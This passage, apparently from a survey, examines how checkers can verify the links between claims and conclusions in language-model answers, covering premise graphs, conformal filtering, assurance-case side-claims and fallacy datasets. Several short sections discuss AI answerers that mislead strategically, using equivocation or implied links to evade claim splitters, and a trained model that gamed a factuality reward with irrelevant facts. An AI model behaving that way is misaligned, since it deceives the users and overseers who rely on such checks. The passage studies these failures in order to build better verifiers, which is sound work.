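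Guan and Hou point out that their training didn't directly reward well-constructed splits. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, not just to the models' small size. But the models were weak, the debates were short and the judge's verdicts were noisy, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments.

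### When the checker does the splitting

FActScore and similar systems avoid a strategic split by having a separate model split the answer. That model has no stake in the answer, so it has no reason to define two overlapping intervals. Using a separate model would usually be safer when the model that wrote the answer might be trying to mislead.

The drawback is that a separate splitter has to infer the answer's intended meaning. It may link a pronoun to the wrong drug, drop a condition, or, like Claimify, discard an ambiguous sentence. The model that wrote the answer could have clarified the meaning in a few words and stated which facts it relied on when it wrote "therefore".

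A separate splitter doesn't fully prevent the answerer from acting strategically either, because the answerer still writes the text. It can use a word in two senses within a paragraph, or put its boldest conclusion in advice that the splitter will leave out.

A checker could combine the two approaches by doing the splitting itself and then cross-examining a copy of the model that wrote the answer about unclear words and missing steps. The checker's questions should not reveal which verdict depends on the reply. The replies would settle what the claims mean, but the checker would still need independent evidence that the claims are true.

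### What happens if training rewards only the claims?

Many answers now come from models that developers have trained to score well on factuality, so the way answers are split may affect how a model learns to write, even if it never does the splitting. This argument rests on incentives rather than experimental results. The claim score ignores how claims are joined, so if a model's reward depends only on that score, training does not discourage bad links. A model might even score lower for stating a doubtful link than for implying it, because the splitter could turn the stated link into another claim that can fail.

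Models do exploit other things that such rewards ignore. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta with VeriScore as part of the reward. Rewarding only the share of supported claims led to short answers with little detail, and rewarding detail as well led to irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

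Their final reward therefore has three parts. With *F* supported claims out of *T*, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}(\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's})$$

Across six benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose by 23.1 points on average and answers contained 23% more supported facts, with no loss of overall helpfulness. The judge in the last part receives the whole answer and might detect a bad inference. But it is meant to compare general quality and relevance, and it might just as easily score an answer higher because an unsupported conclusion makes it sound decisive.

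An independent reproduction in October 2026 was less encouraging. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran five such methods on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that none significantly outperformed the untrained version on a common benchmark. With the Meta method, 36% of the biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. This is partly because the formula's first term rises with the number of supported claims, from 0.83 for five out of five to 0.98 for 50 out of 50. This run used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it isn't a full test of the method.

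Other recent rewards also focus on the claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a checklist of facts and for making true claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with one that uses a reward like Meta's and another that uses an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved evidence.

None of these rewards has a separate term for whether the claims support the conclusion. The reported results cover supported claims, the amount of detail, coverage and overall preference, so they can't show whether or how training changed the links between claims and conclusions. The irrelevant facts make the incentive argument more plausible, but they don't show that the model draws false conclusions. To test the argument directly, researchers could give a model the same verified facts before and after training and compare how often its conclusions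 follow from them.

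## How can each reasoning step be tied to the premises it uses?

To test whether a conclusion follows from an answer's facts, a checker needs to identify which facts the conclusion relies on. One way is to turn the answer into a graph in which each claim points back to the earlier claims it uses, called its premises. The pointers never form a loop, so no claim can support itself. The checker then tests whether each claim is true and whether it follows from its premises.

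*Graph of Verification* (2025) contains a small example. Someone starts in 1st place, falls back five places, moves ahead two, falls behind three and jumps ahead one. The answer works out four positions:

| Claim | Premises | What follows from the premises | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6th place | The start, the fall of five | 6th | 6th |
| B: 8th place | A, the gain of two | 4th | 4th |
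| C: 11th place | B, the fall of three | 11th | 7th |
| D: 12th place | C, the gain of one | 10th | 6th |

Claim B is wrong, because moving ahead two places from 6th gives 4th. The arithmetic in claim C is correct, but it starts from B, so C is also false. Claim D starts from a false position and then counts in the wrong direction. Claim A doesn't use B, so it is unaffected.

A checker that looked only at the arithmetic in each step would pass C. The weakest-link rule would reject the final position because B fails, but someone would have to follow the pointers to see that A is still usable.

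### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, applied this idea to maths problems in February 2025. A premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC) is a solution in which every step comes with a list of its premises. Let *F*(*s* | *P*) be 1 if step *s* can be verified from the steps in *P* alone, and 0 if not. The premises *P<sub>i</sub>* of step *s<sub>i</sub>* are earlier steps that satisfy

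$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

In other words, the premises are enough to verify the step, and it needs every one of them.

The researchers tried two ways of extracting premises. In the first, a model receives a step and everything before it, and lists all the step's premises at once. In the second, the model checks every pair of steps separately, which takes 190 questions for a 20-step solution. The pairwise method took more questions and was usually less precise, because models also counted indirect premises. In the example above, a model might list A as a premise of C, although C uses A only through B.

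With the first method, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises and Llama-3.1-70B found 96% to 98%, depending on the set of problems. Between 69% and 86% of the steps the models listed were real premises. Mukherjee and colleagues worry more about missing premises than extra ones, because a step may be impossible to verify without a premise it needs.

The check then has three parts:

1. A model looks at the step by itself for mistakes in the mathematics.
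2. The model sees the step with its premises, and nothing else, and judges whether they are logically consistent.
3. A program follows the pointers and marks any step that passed both tests but has a wrong premise.

The first two parts find native errors, where the mistake is in the step itself. The third finds accumulation errors, where the step is valid but an earlier mistake makes it unreliable. In the example, B and D are native errors and C is an accumulation error.

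For comparison, the same models saw the whole solution up to each step and classified the step directly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of problems, and accuracy was higher with PARC in 27 of the 28 comparisons. For GPT-4o, the gain was between 4 and 11 points. The table shows the percentage of steps classified correctly in wrong solutions to school maths problems:

| True type of step | Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution | Llama-3.1-70B, PARC | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, PARC |
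|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Native error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The gain was largest for accumulation errors, but the shorter context may not be the main reason. When given the whole solution, the model had to choose between all the error types at once, whereas with PARC it answered simpler questions and a program did the tracing. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

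PARC also made the models reject more correct steps. In correct solutions to competition problems, accuracy fell from 96% to 78% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 99% to 92% for GPT-4o.

The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its premise labels in four and its error labels in five. Models also detected errors inserted by GPT-4o more easily than errors that arose naturally, so tests with inserted errors can overstate a checker's accuracy.

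### When the checker is unsure about a premise

PARC treats each premise as either right or wrong, but a checker may be only 60% sure of one. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, handle this with a method called ARES:

1. Start with the facts given in the question.
2. Ask a model how likely it is that the next step follows from the current premises.
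3. Add the step to the premises with that probability, as if tossing a weighted coin.
4. Continue to the last step, repeat the whole process many times, and average the probabilities for each step.

Suppose claim B in the example gets a probability of 0.1, and claim C gets 0.95 when B is among the premises and 0 when it isn't. The score for C is then 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, even though C's arithmetic is correct.

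On artificial logic puzzles designed so that one error spreads through many later steps, ARES with GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 90.3. The best alternative, a model that judged the whole chain at once, scored 62.8. In one puzzle, a solution used a rule that didn't exist to derive the symbol SG, then correctly applied a real rule to SG. The model that judged the whole chain caught the first error but accepted the second step, even though that step depended on SG.

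ARES's advantage almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. It scored 64.0 on one set of maths solutions, against 64.3 for the model that read everything, and 70.8 on a set of long reasoning texts, against 69.9 for the best alternative. You et al. point out that errors spread less in these texts and that annotators didn't always mark the errors that did spread.

ARES comes with a statistical guarantee. For *m* steps, the estimated scores are all within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs *N* satisfies

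$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten steps, 265 runs are enough to get within 0.1 of the exact value with 90% probability. But that value is only the score the model would produce with unlimited runs. If the model wrongly rates a step as following from its premises, more runs only make the estimate of that wrong score more precise.

### Removing claims without leaving gaps

Some systems try to make an answer more reliable by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong, but doing this one claim at a time can spoil an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows an eight-step solution to a problem about points on a line. The seventh step contains an arithmetic error, which makes the final answer wrong. A filter that scores each claim separately removes both false steps, but also the second step,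 which gives an expression for the slope. The third step begins "Setting these equal gives", and readers can no longer tell what "these" are.

Every remaining claim is true, so the filtered text would get a perfect claim score. Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality. Let *X* be the question and *C*<sub>true</sub> the background knowledge that the answer may take for granted. An ordered list of claims *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>* is coherently factual if

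$$\text{every } y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

Which facts count as background knowledge depends on the question. An answer can usually use the fact that √2 is irrational without proof, but not when the task is to prove it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the same proof to illustrate the standard. The claim that *p*² is even is acceptable only if the earlier claim that *p*² = 2*q*² has been kept.

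To apply the standard, a model draws a deducibility graph, which shows which other claims each claim depends on. An ideal graph would also trace every sound claim back to the question or to background knowledge, so a filter could keep just those claims. Nobody can draw such graphs reliably, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues use approximate ones, which don't identify the false claims and may contain unnecessary links. The only requirement is that a true claim has enough support when the text still includes every claim it depends on in the graph, directly or indirectly.

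The filter uses a risk score for each claim. GPT-4 writes five other answers to the same question, and a claim that appears in few of them gets a high score. In one version, a claim's score also depends on the claims that build on it. The filter first removes claims that score above a chosen cut-off, then removes every claim that depends on a removed claim.

Conformal prediction, a general statistical technique, sets the cut-off using labelled examples:

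1. Take *n* answers that people can label, and choose an acceptable error rate α.
2. Raise the cut-off for each answer until the remaining text first contains a false or unsupported claim. Call that value the answer's breaking point.
3. Sort the breaking points from lowest to highest. With 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, the tenth lowest is the limit.
4. For a new answer, use the highest cut-off below the limit.

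A new answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 breaking points. It has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, and only then can the filter let a bad claim through. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the filtered answer is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit means the filter isn't much stricter than necessary. With 99 examples and α = 10%, between 90% and 91% of filtered answers should be coherently factual.

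On competition maths problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Filtering claims independently missed the target for coherent factuality. Removing unsupported claims after independent filtering gave coherent answers but often overshot the target, so users would lose more text than the target required.

The researchers also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. Without this step, 28% of its solutions contained errors.

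| Chosen error rate | Errors after completing coherent text | Errors after completing independently filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

The strictest independent filter hardly helped, perhaps because it left so many gaps in the solutions. Two models that graded the filtered solutions also made fewer mistakes on the coherent ones, which suggests that keeping the premises makes solutions easier to check.

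### What the guarantee covers

Under the guarantee, at least 90% of whole answers should contain no false or unsupported claim. But this is an average over all questions, so the rate could be 98% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones, and users can't tell from the guarantee which kind they have asked.

It also doesn't ensure a useful answer. A filter that deleted every claim would leave no false ones, and true, well-supported claims that don't address the question would also pass. In the maths experiment with a 10% error rate, only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions still contained the correct final answer. The share was the same with independent filtering.

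The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new answers come from the same mix as the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists several ways this can fail, such as a change in how users word their questions or a switch to another model. A company that calibrated its filter on school maths could not rely on the guarantee for medical advice.

The lower limit of 90% does not require valid graphs, although the upper limit does. If poor graphs leave gaps in the labelled answers, more of those answers have low breaking points, and the cut-off becomes stricter. However, this protection works only if people judge the filtered text directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with labels that were easier to collect. Annotators judged each claim on the assumption that everything it depended on in the graph was true. A text counted as coherent if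 it contained no bad claims and, according to the graph, no claim had lost its support. If the graph lacks a link, a text with a gap can therefore still be labelled coherent.

On the competition problems, the researchers compared the results with direct human judgements, and the method met its targets. On a second dataset of word problems, they had only the cheaper labels, and the results were somewhat off target.

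The method also can't remove anything until the answer is complete. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of control while the model is still writing.

### Scientific answers

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extends coherent factuality to science. Each statement must agree with established scientific laws as well as follow from earlier statements. The system checks each statement as the model writes it, using rules for matters such as the conservation of energy and a language model for less clear-cut ones. If a statement fails, the model tries again from the last point that passed.

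Mo and colleagues report that the system kept 80% of the claims in physics answers at a 90% target, compared with 65% for independent filtering. It answered 50.1% of the physics questions correctly, and 91.7% of its statements were scientifically valid. But a version without the graph did better on the same questions, with 53.1% correct and 92.1% valid. The results on two other sets of questions were mixed, so the evidence doesn't show that the graph was responsible for the system's performance.

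The paper also reports GPT-4's accuracy on the physics questions inconsistently, as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. Long passages repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues' wording, including their account of a failed attempt to draw graphs for biographies. The paper shows how the idea might work in science, but its figures are weak evidence that it does.

### Showing the graph to people

People can use these graphs as well. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for the long reasoning texts that some models write before answering. It splits the text into sentences, picks out those that can be verified, and uses PARC's single-prompt method to build a "premise tree". A web search checks the facts, and a solver tests whether each step follows from its premises. The user sees suspected errors in red, with lines to the later steps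 they affect.

One participant looked into a question about the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. The model first gave some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". By following the lines, he saw that later steps repeated these statistics as established facts, though the model had found no new evidence. A splitter that took only the later sentences would have lost the hedge.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two cases. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading. Some found the many crossing lines hard to follow. Nobody did the same tasks without the tool, so the ratings don't show that it made people more accurate.

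*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing several ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants' judgments of whether the reasoning was right were accurate 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. They found the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the graph. Accuracy on the first task was 80.6% with an interactive version of the text, so more than half of that gain may come from the interactivity rather than the graph.

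ReasonDiag's automatic error detection was less convincing. In 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 verifiable sentences, it found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% when GPT-5 simply judged each sentence. But only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it, using the same links that help to trace real errors.

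### When the graph itself is wrong

In all these systems a model draws the graph, and early checks of the graphs were small. Rubin-Toles and colleagues examined ten graphs by GPT-4o and ten by Llama-3.1-70B. All of GPT-4o's graphs met their definition, but only four of Llama's did. GPT-4o also had trouble with long answers such as biographies, where its graphs made no sense and contained loops because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

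*ReasoningFlow* (2025) criticises PARC and a similar earlier system for relying entirely on models to label premises. This criticism overlooks the 71 samples that PARC's developers checked by hand, but those samples don't measure how well models draw graphs in other subjects. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reported 85.3% agreement between a model's link labels and people's, based on only 95 links.

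*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, October 2026) reports a much larger test, using 2,417 questions that require several facts and already have a correct graph. Nine models received all the steps and only had to link them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, getting every link right in 98.6% of the graphs, compared with 77.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. In 19% of Llama's graphs, the main fault was a shortcut, usually a link that skipped an intermediate step and went straight to the final answer.

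Models did worse when they had to work out the steps as well. The table shows the share of correct links they recovered:

| Facts needed | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Three | 48% | 64% | 88% |
| Four | 34% | 48% | 81% |

These figures are generous, because a link counted as recovered if the model connected the two steps by any route. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the questions were short and tidy, and long answers in ordinary prose are probably harder.

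Wrong links affected the results even when a graph looked sound. Liu and colleagues tested 446 graphs produced by Llama-3.1-70B. The graphs had no loops and connected every step to the final answer, but each had at least one wrong or missing link. A program that calculated the final answer from these links had an F1 score of 59.9, compared with 65.7 when it used the correct links. When the links only appeared in a model's prompt, the score hardly changed. Graph errors therefore matter most when a system depends on the graph, as PARC and the coherent filter do.

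In the coherent filter, an unnecessary link can make the filter delete a sound claim, while a missing link can make it keep a claim whose support it has deleted. In PARC, a missing link can stop the program from tracing an accumulation error.

Outside mathematics, a checker can miss a bad step even when the graph includes every premise. In the migraine example, the advice that a man of 70 can take the drug seems to rely on the finding that it reduced migraine days. The trial enrolled only adults under 65, but that fact doesn't support the advice, so by PARC's definition it isn't a premise. A checker that sees only the premises would not see the age limit, which is the best reason to reject the step.

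Adding true facts to a valid mathematical deduction never makes it invalid. Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume in their method that a claim deducible from some statements stays deducible when other sound statements join them. In medical advice, though, a further true fact can undermine a conclusion. A graph for such answers would also need links from each claim to the facts that count against it, and the checker would need both kinds of link.

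## Can the unstated links in ordinary prose be written out and checked?

An arrow in a graph of claims can show that a conclusion relies on an earlier fact without showing why the fact supports it. Ordinary prose usually leaves out the reason too. "The road is icy, so drive slowly" doesn't mention that cars take longer to stop on ice, because readers already know that. Readers fill such gaps automatically, so they can easily overlook a gap that no true statement would fill.

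The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the missing statement a warrant. It justifies the step from evidence to conclusion. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) applies the idea to a team that adjusts a classifier until its results no longer correlate with a protected attribute, such as sex. Even accurate measurements justify a claim about the system only if the adjustment method is reliable and appropriate. That condition is the warrant, and it is hard to question until someone states it.

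### Side-claims in assurance cases

Engineers face the same problem in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or reliable. An assurance case divides a main claim into subclaims and supports them with evidence. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, divide the claim that a software testing process is sound into three subclaims: the method of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the team tested the actual software.

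All three could be true and the testing could still be flawed if something else went wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side-claim, that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests. It needs its own evidence, just like the subclaims. If *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>n</sub>* are the subclaims, *W* the side-claim and *C* the main claim, then

$$S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \not\Rightarrow C \qquad\text{but}\qquad S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \wedge W \Rightarrow C$$

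Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that reads "something missing here" for when nobody can support the side-claim yet. The placeholder stays in the argument as an unsupported claim, so the gap isn't forgotten.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that claims it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. The subclaims cover three activities, and the side-claim is that these follow one another without delay. The side-claim makes the step to the conclusion logically valid. An evaluator can still doubt that there would be no delay, but now knows exactly what to investigate.

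Each side-claim is also one more statement that could be false. For a fragment of a safety case with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95. The calculation assumes the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them.

A link can also have its own rating. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) attaches two judgements to every link: how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how credible it is if the premise is false. With ordinary probabilities and a premise *E*, the calculation would be

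$$P(C) = P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Suppose a checker gives a 99% chance that the migraine drug reduced migraine days in the trial. It gives the advice about the father a 40% chance of being right if that result is true and 35% if it is false. The advice then has about a 40% chance of being right overall. The trial result is almost certain but makes little difference to the advice, because it is weak evidence about whether the drug is safe for him.

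### The migraine answer with its links written out

The advice in the migraine answer relied on three unstated links. The table adds a fourth and gives an invented finding for each.

| Linking claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve weeks are long enough to reveal the drug's harms. | Researchers followed the same patients for three more years and found no new harms. | Supported |
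| The liver damage from the maker's earlier drug is no reason to avoid the new one. | A regulator traced the damage to an ingredient that the new drug doesn't contain. | Supported |
| What holds for adults under 65 also holds for a man of 70. | No study includes anyone over 65, and the leaflet describes safety at that age as unknown. | Fails |
| Nothing else about the father rules the drug out. | The answer doesn't mention his other illnesses or medicines. | Cannot be judged |

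The link about age fails, so the trial gives no good reason to think the drug is safe for the father, though this doesn't prove that the drug would harm him. The last row is a side-claim like the one about software tests, and a careful checker would replace it with "something missing here".

If the answer's five original claims pass as before, seven of the nine claims now pass, for a claim score of 78%. The checker still needs something like Ought's weakest-link rule to reject the advice.

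### Stating the false premise

A person can fill in such a table for one short answer, but checking many answers would require a model. The dataset in *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests part of this skill using false health claims that cite real scientific studies. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection, but it included no experiments on people and concerned SARS-CoV-1, a different virus. The claim follows only with two more premises, that the effect would also occur in people and that the two viruses respond alike. In the notation above, *S* is a real finding, *C* is a false claim and *W* is the fallacious premise that joins them.

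The dataset has 184 such arguments with 435 gaps, taken from articles by the fact-checking site HealthFeedback. For each gap, a model received the false claim, the accurate finding and a passage about the study that exposed the gap. It had to write the fallacious premise and choose which of nine kinds of fallacy it was. In a separate test, the model received a premise written by an annotator and only had to classify it. The table shows results with a prompt that defined each fallacy:

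| | LLaMA 2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right fallacy when it had to write the premise | 22% | 32% |
| Chose the right fallacy when it received the premise | 58% | 74% |
| Wrote a premise that people judged would bridge the gap | 23% | 67% |

Both models classified the fallacy far more accurately when given the premise, which is evidence for writing links out. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, though, because annotators had written each premise to fit a particular fallacy. GPT-4 wrote suitable premises more often (87%) when the prompt gave each fallacy's logical form instead of a definition. LLaMA 2 often just repeated parts of its input.

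Grading the premises was also difficult. The best automatic measure had a correlation of only 0.21 with human judgement, so Glockner and colleagues recommend having people read the results.

Both models are long out of date, but researchers still use the dataset. *MisSynth* (2025), for instance, uses synthetic data to improve how models classify the dataset's fallacies.

Missci requires models to write out unstated links but doesn't test whether they can verify them. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) describes the task as starting from a claim already known to be incorrect, so a model that found a fallacy in every argument, including sound ones, would not be penalized. Annotators had also already found the passage that reveals the fallacy, and finding it may be the hardest part of the work.

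### Checking claims about causes

*CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the link holds in claims that one thing caused another. One example is the claim that military crises reduced the purity of Roman silver coins. A checker could confirm both the crises and the drop in purity without learning whether one caused the other. The missing steps are that the military crises led to a financial crisis, that Rome responded by issuing more currency, and that it put less silver in each coin.

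GPT-4 wrote evidence and arguments for and against each claim, and people edited them. Models then had to decide whether the material supported or refuted the claim. The starting facts included those at the beginning of the chain and some irrelevant ones. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge the claim from the starting facts | 62.5% |
| Judge the claim from the starting facts and a finished argument | 72.8% |
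| Judge the claim from all the evidence and build the argument | 72.5% |
| Judge the claim from the starting facts and build the argument | 57.0% |

A finished argument helped every model in the study. The best model, a small one trained on the dataset, improved from 78.9% to 90.4% accuracy. But each argument was written either to support the claim or to refute it, so some of the gain may come from the argument revealing the answer.

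The last row is closest to what a checker of ordinary prose has to do, because GPT-4 had to supply the intermediate steps itself. GPT-4 did worse here than when it judged the claim without writing an argument. In a sample of 50 cases, people found 58% of its arguments coherent, compared with 62% when it had all the evidence.

CheckWhy checks the causal link only against the supplied material. Si and colleagues point out that its labels may not match what happened in the real world.

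*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) uses fixed rules to check causal links. Its system extracts events from the claim and the evidence and looks for four relations between them: causing, preventing, enabling and intending. It can then combine these relations, so if a vaccine causes an immune response and the response prevents infection, it can infer that the vaccine prevents infection. If one event causes another in the claim but prevents it in the evidence, the system reports a contradiction.

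One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. The claim is that exercising daily causes muscle fatigue over time, and the evidence is that daily low-intensity exercise prevents chronic muscle fatigue. The system drops "low-intensity", treats both as statements about "exercising daily", and correctly applies the rule to find a contradiction. But both statements could be true, because hard exercise could cause fatigue while gentle exercise prevents it.

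The system also needs relations between events in the claim and events in the evidence, and these may not appear in any source. In one version, a language model supplies these relations, and it was right in 33 of the 40 cases that the researchers checked. The rules apply only to claims about causes, so they would not cover the step from a trial result to advice about a particular patient.

### Listing relations before splitting

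The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, from February 2026, looks for relations before it writes any claims. It is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that works on one sentence at a time, with the user's question and two sentences on either side as context:

1. It keeps the part of the sentence that someone could verify and drops the rest.
2. It rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone.
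3. It lists the relations in the rewritten sentence, such as attribution, cause, time, comparison, negation and membership.
4. It splits the sentence into claims that should preserve those relations.

Writing out unstated links can work well. One sentence describes the footballer Ronaldo as the youngest member, at 17, of the Brazilian squad that won the 1994 World Cup. The model noted the relation in time and wrote that he was 17 when Brazil won. Another sentence says that Lina Medina lived a fairly private life after her son's birth and "later married in 1970". The model listed this sequence too, but its second claim, "Lina Medina married in 1970", left out "later".

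The researchers trained the model on examples from a much larger model. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a quality checklist. All the splitters in the table used the same Llama model. F1 is the average over supported and unsupported texts in six test settings.

| Splitter | F1 | Claims per text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 65.5 | 22.9 |
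| VeriScore prompt | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| Relation-first prompt, before training | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| Relation-first prompt, after training | 71.8 | 8.1 |

Before training, the relation-first prompt did slightly worse than VeriScore's prompt, which has no relation step. However, only the VeriScore prompt included worked examples. Most of the improvement seems to come from training. No experiment removed only the relation step, so its effect is unknown.

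The relations the model found are used only to write better claims. The checker is never given the list of relations, and a sentence passes if all its claims pass. The quality checklist covers qualifiers and clear references, but not whether the claims together preserve those relations.

Like Claimify, this splitter would drop the migraine advice at the start, because its prompt excludes suggestions and "pure conclusions/summaries". Splitting one sentence at a time also makes it hard to capture a relation that spans several sentences, as this "therefore" does.

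### Claims that need an inference

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries against their source text and verifies some inferences. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and sorts them into two main types. An extractive claim can be directly supported or refuted by a passage in the source. Two small models check it, and it fails only if both reject it. An inferential claim requires reasoning from the source. GPT-4o lists facts that bear on it, judges whether they support it, then writes out the reasoning in numbered steps and checks each one.

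In an example from the prompts, the source gives 1897 as the year a chemist first synthesised aspirin, and the claim is that this happened over a century ago. The model adds that the current year is 2025 and that 1897 is more than 100 years earlier. The added year is already out of date, but the conclusion still holds.

HalluTree's average balanced accuracy on five datasets was 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o judging whole summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, scored higher, at 76.1%. HalluTree had the highest score (83.7%) on claims from Wikipedia, 58% of which were inferential, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored nearly as high (83.0%).

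Average accuracy fell to 67.2% when the researchers treated every claim as extractive, and to 72.6% when they treated every claim as inferential. They conclude that the two types need different checks, but the results are hard to interpret. In summaries of CNN articles, treating every claim as extractive lowered accuracy by 10 points, even though only about 2% of the claims were inferential. So few claims seem unlikely to explain the whole drop.

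HalluTree verifies the link between the source and a claim in the summary. It doesn't look for unstated links between the summary's own claims, and it leaves out advice and opinions. Its numbered reasoning lets a reader see which premise a verdict depends on.

### Why someone still has to judge an inference

Even a complete list of links would not remove the need for judgement. Lewis Carroll illustrated this in 1895 with a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises:

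- *A*: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- *B*: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But it doesn't accept the conclusion *Z*, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades it to accept a third premise, that if *A* and *B* are true, *Z* must be true. Call this *C*. The tortoise still doesn't accept *Z*, so Achilles adds *D*, that if *A*, *B* and *C* are true, *Z* must be true. However many premises he adds, the tortoise can always ask for another:

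$$C = (A \wedge B) \to Z, \qquad D = (A \wedge B \wedge C) \to Z, \qquad \dots$$

Bertrand Russell responded by distinguishing "if *p*, then *q*" from "*p*, therefore *q*". The first is a statement that can go on a list of claims, while the second is an inference that someone has to make. Even if a checker accepts the facts about the migraine trial and the claim that results for younger adults also hold at 70, it must still infer the conclusion from them.

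That last step can be very simple, however. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues recommend only two rules for deductive steps. One joins statements with "and", and the other derives *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Even a weak checker should be able to apply both rules. The difficult questions then become side-claims, and the checker can look for evidence for them.

This works only if evidence could confirm or refute the side-claim. "If these five facts are true, your father can take the drug for years" would make the argument valid, but no source is likely to discuss it. "What holds for adults under 65 also holds at 70" is general enough to investigate.

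Barrett and colleagues warn that even with simple rules, an argument can be circular or use a key word in two senses, as the dishonest debater did with "between" in the primes debate.

### Whose premise is it?

A model that writes out a missing link has to guess which premise the answerer had in mind, and several may fit. Missci includes the claim, based on a study of the virus's spike protein, that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair. Someone could reach that conclusion by overlooking the difference between the virus's protein and the vaccine's, or by assuming that the two behave alike.

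People may also make a false claim after skimming a study and missing the limits that undermine the claim. Glockner and colleagues therefore look for the premises that the claim would need given all the relevant content of the study, rather than trying to reconstruct what the person was thinking. By that standard, the age limit in the migraine trial counts against the advice whether or not the answerer considered it.

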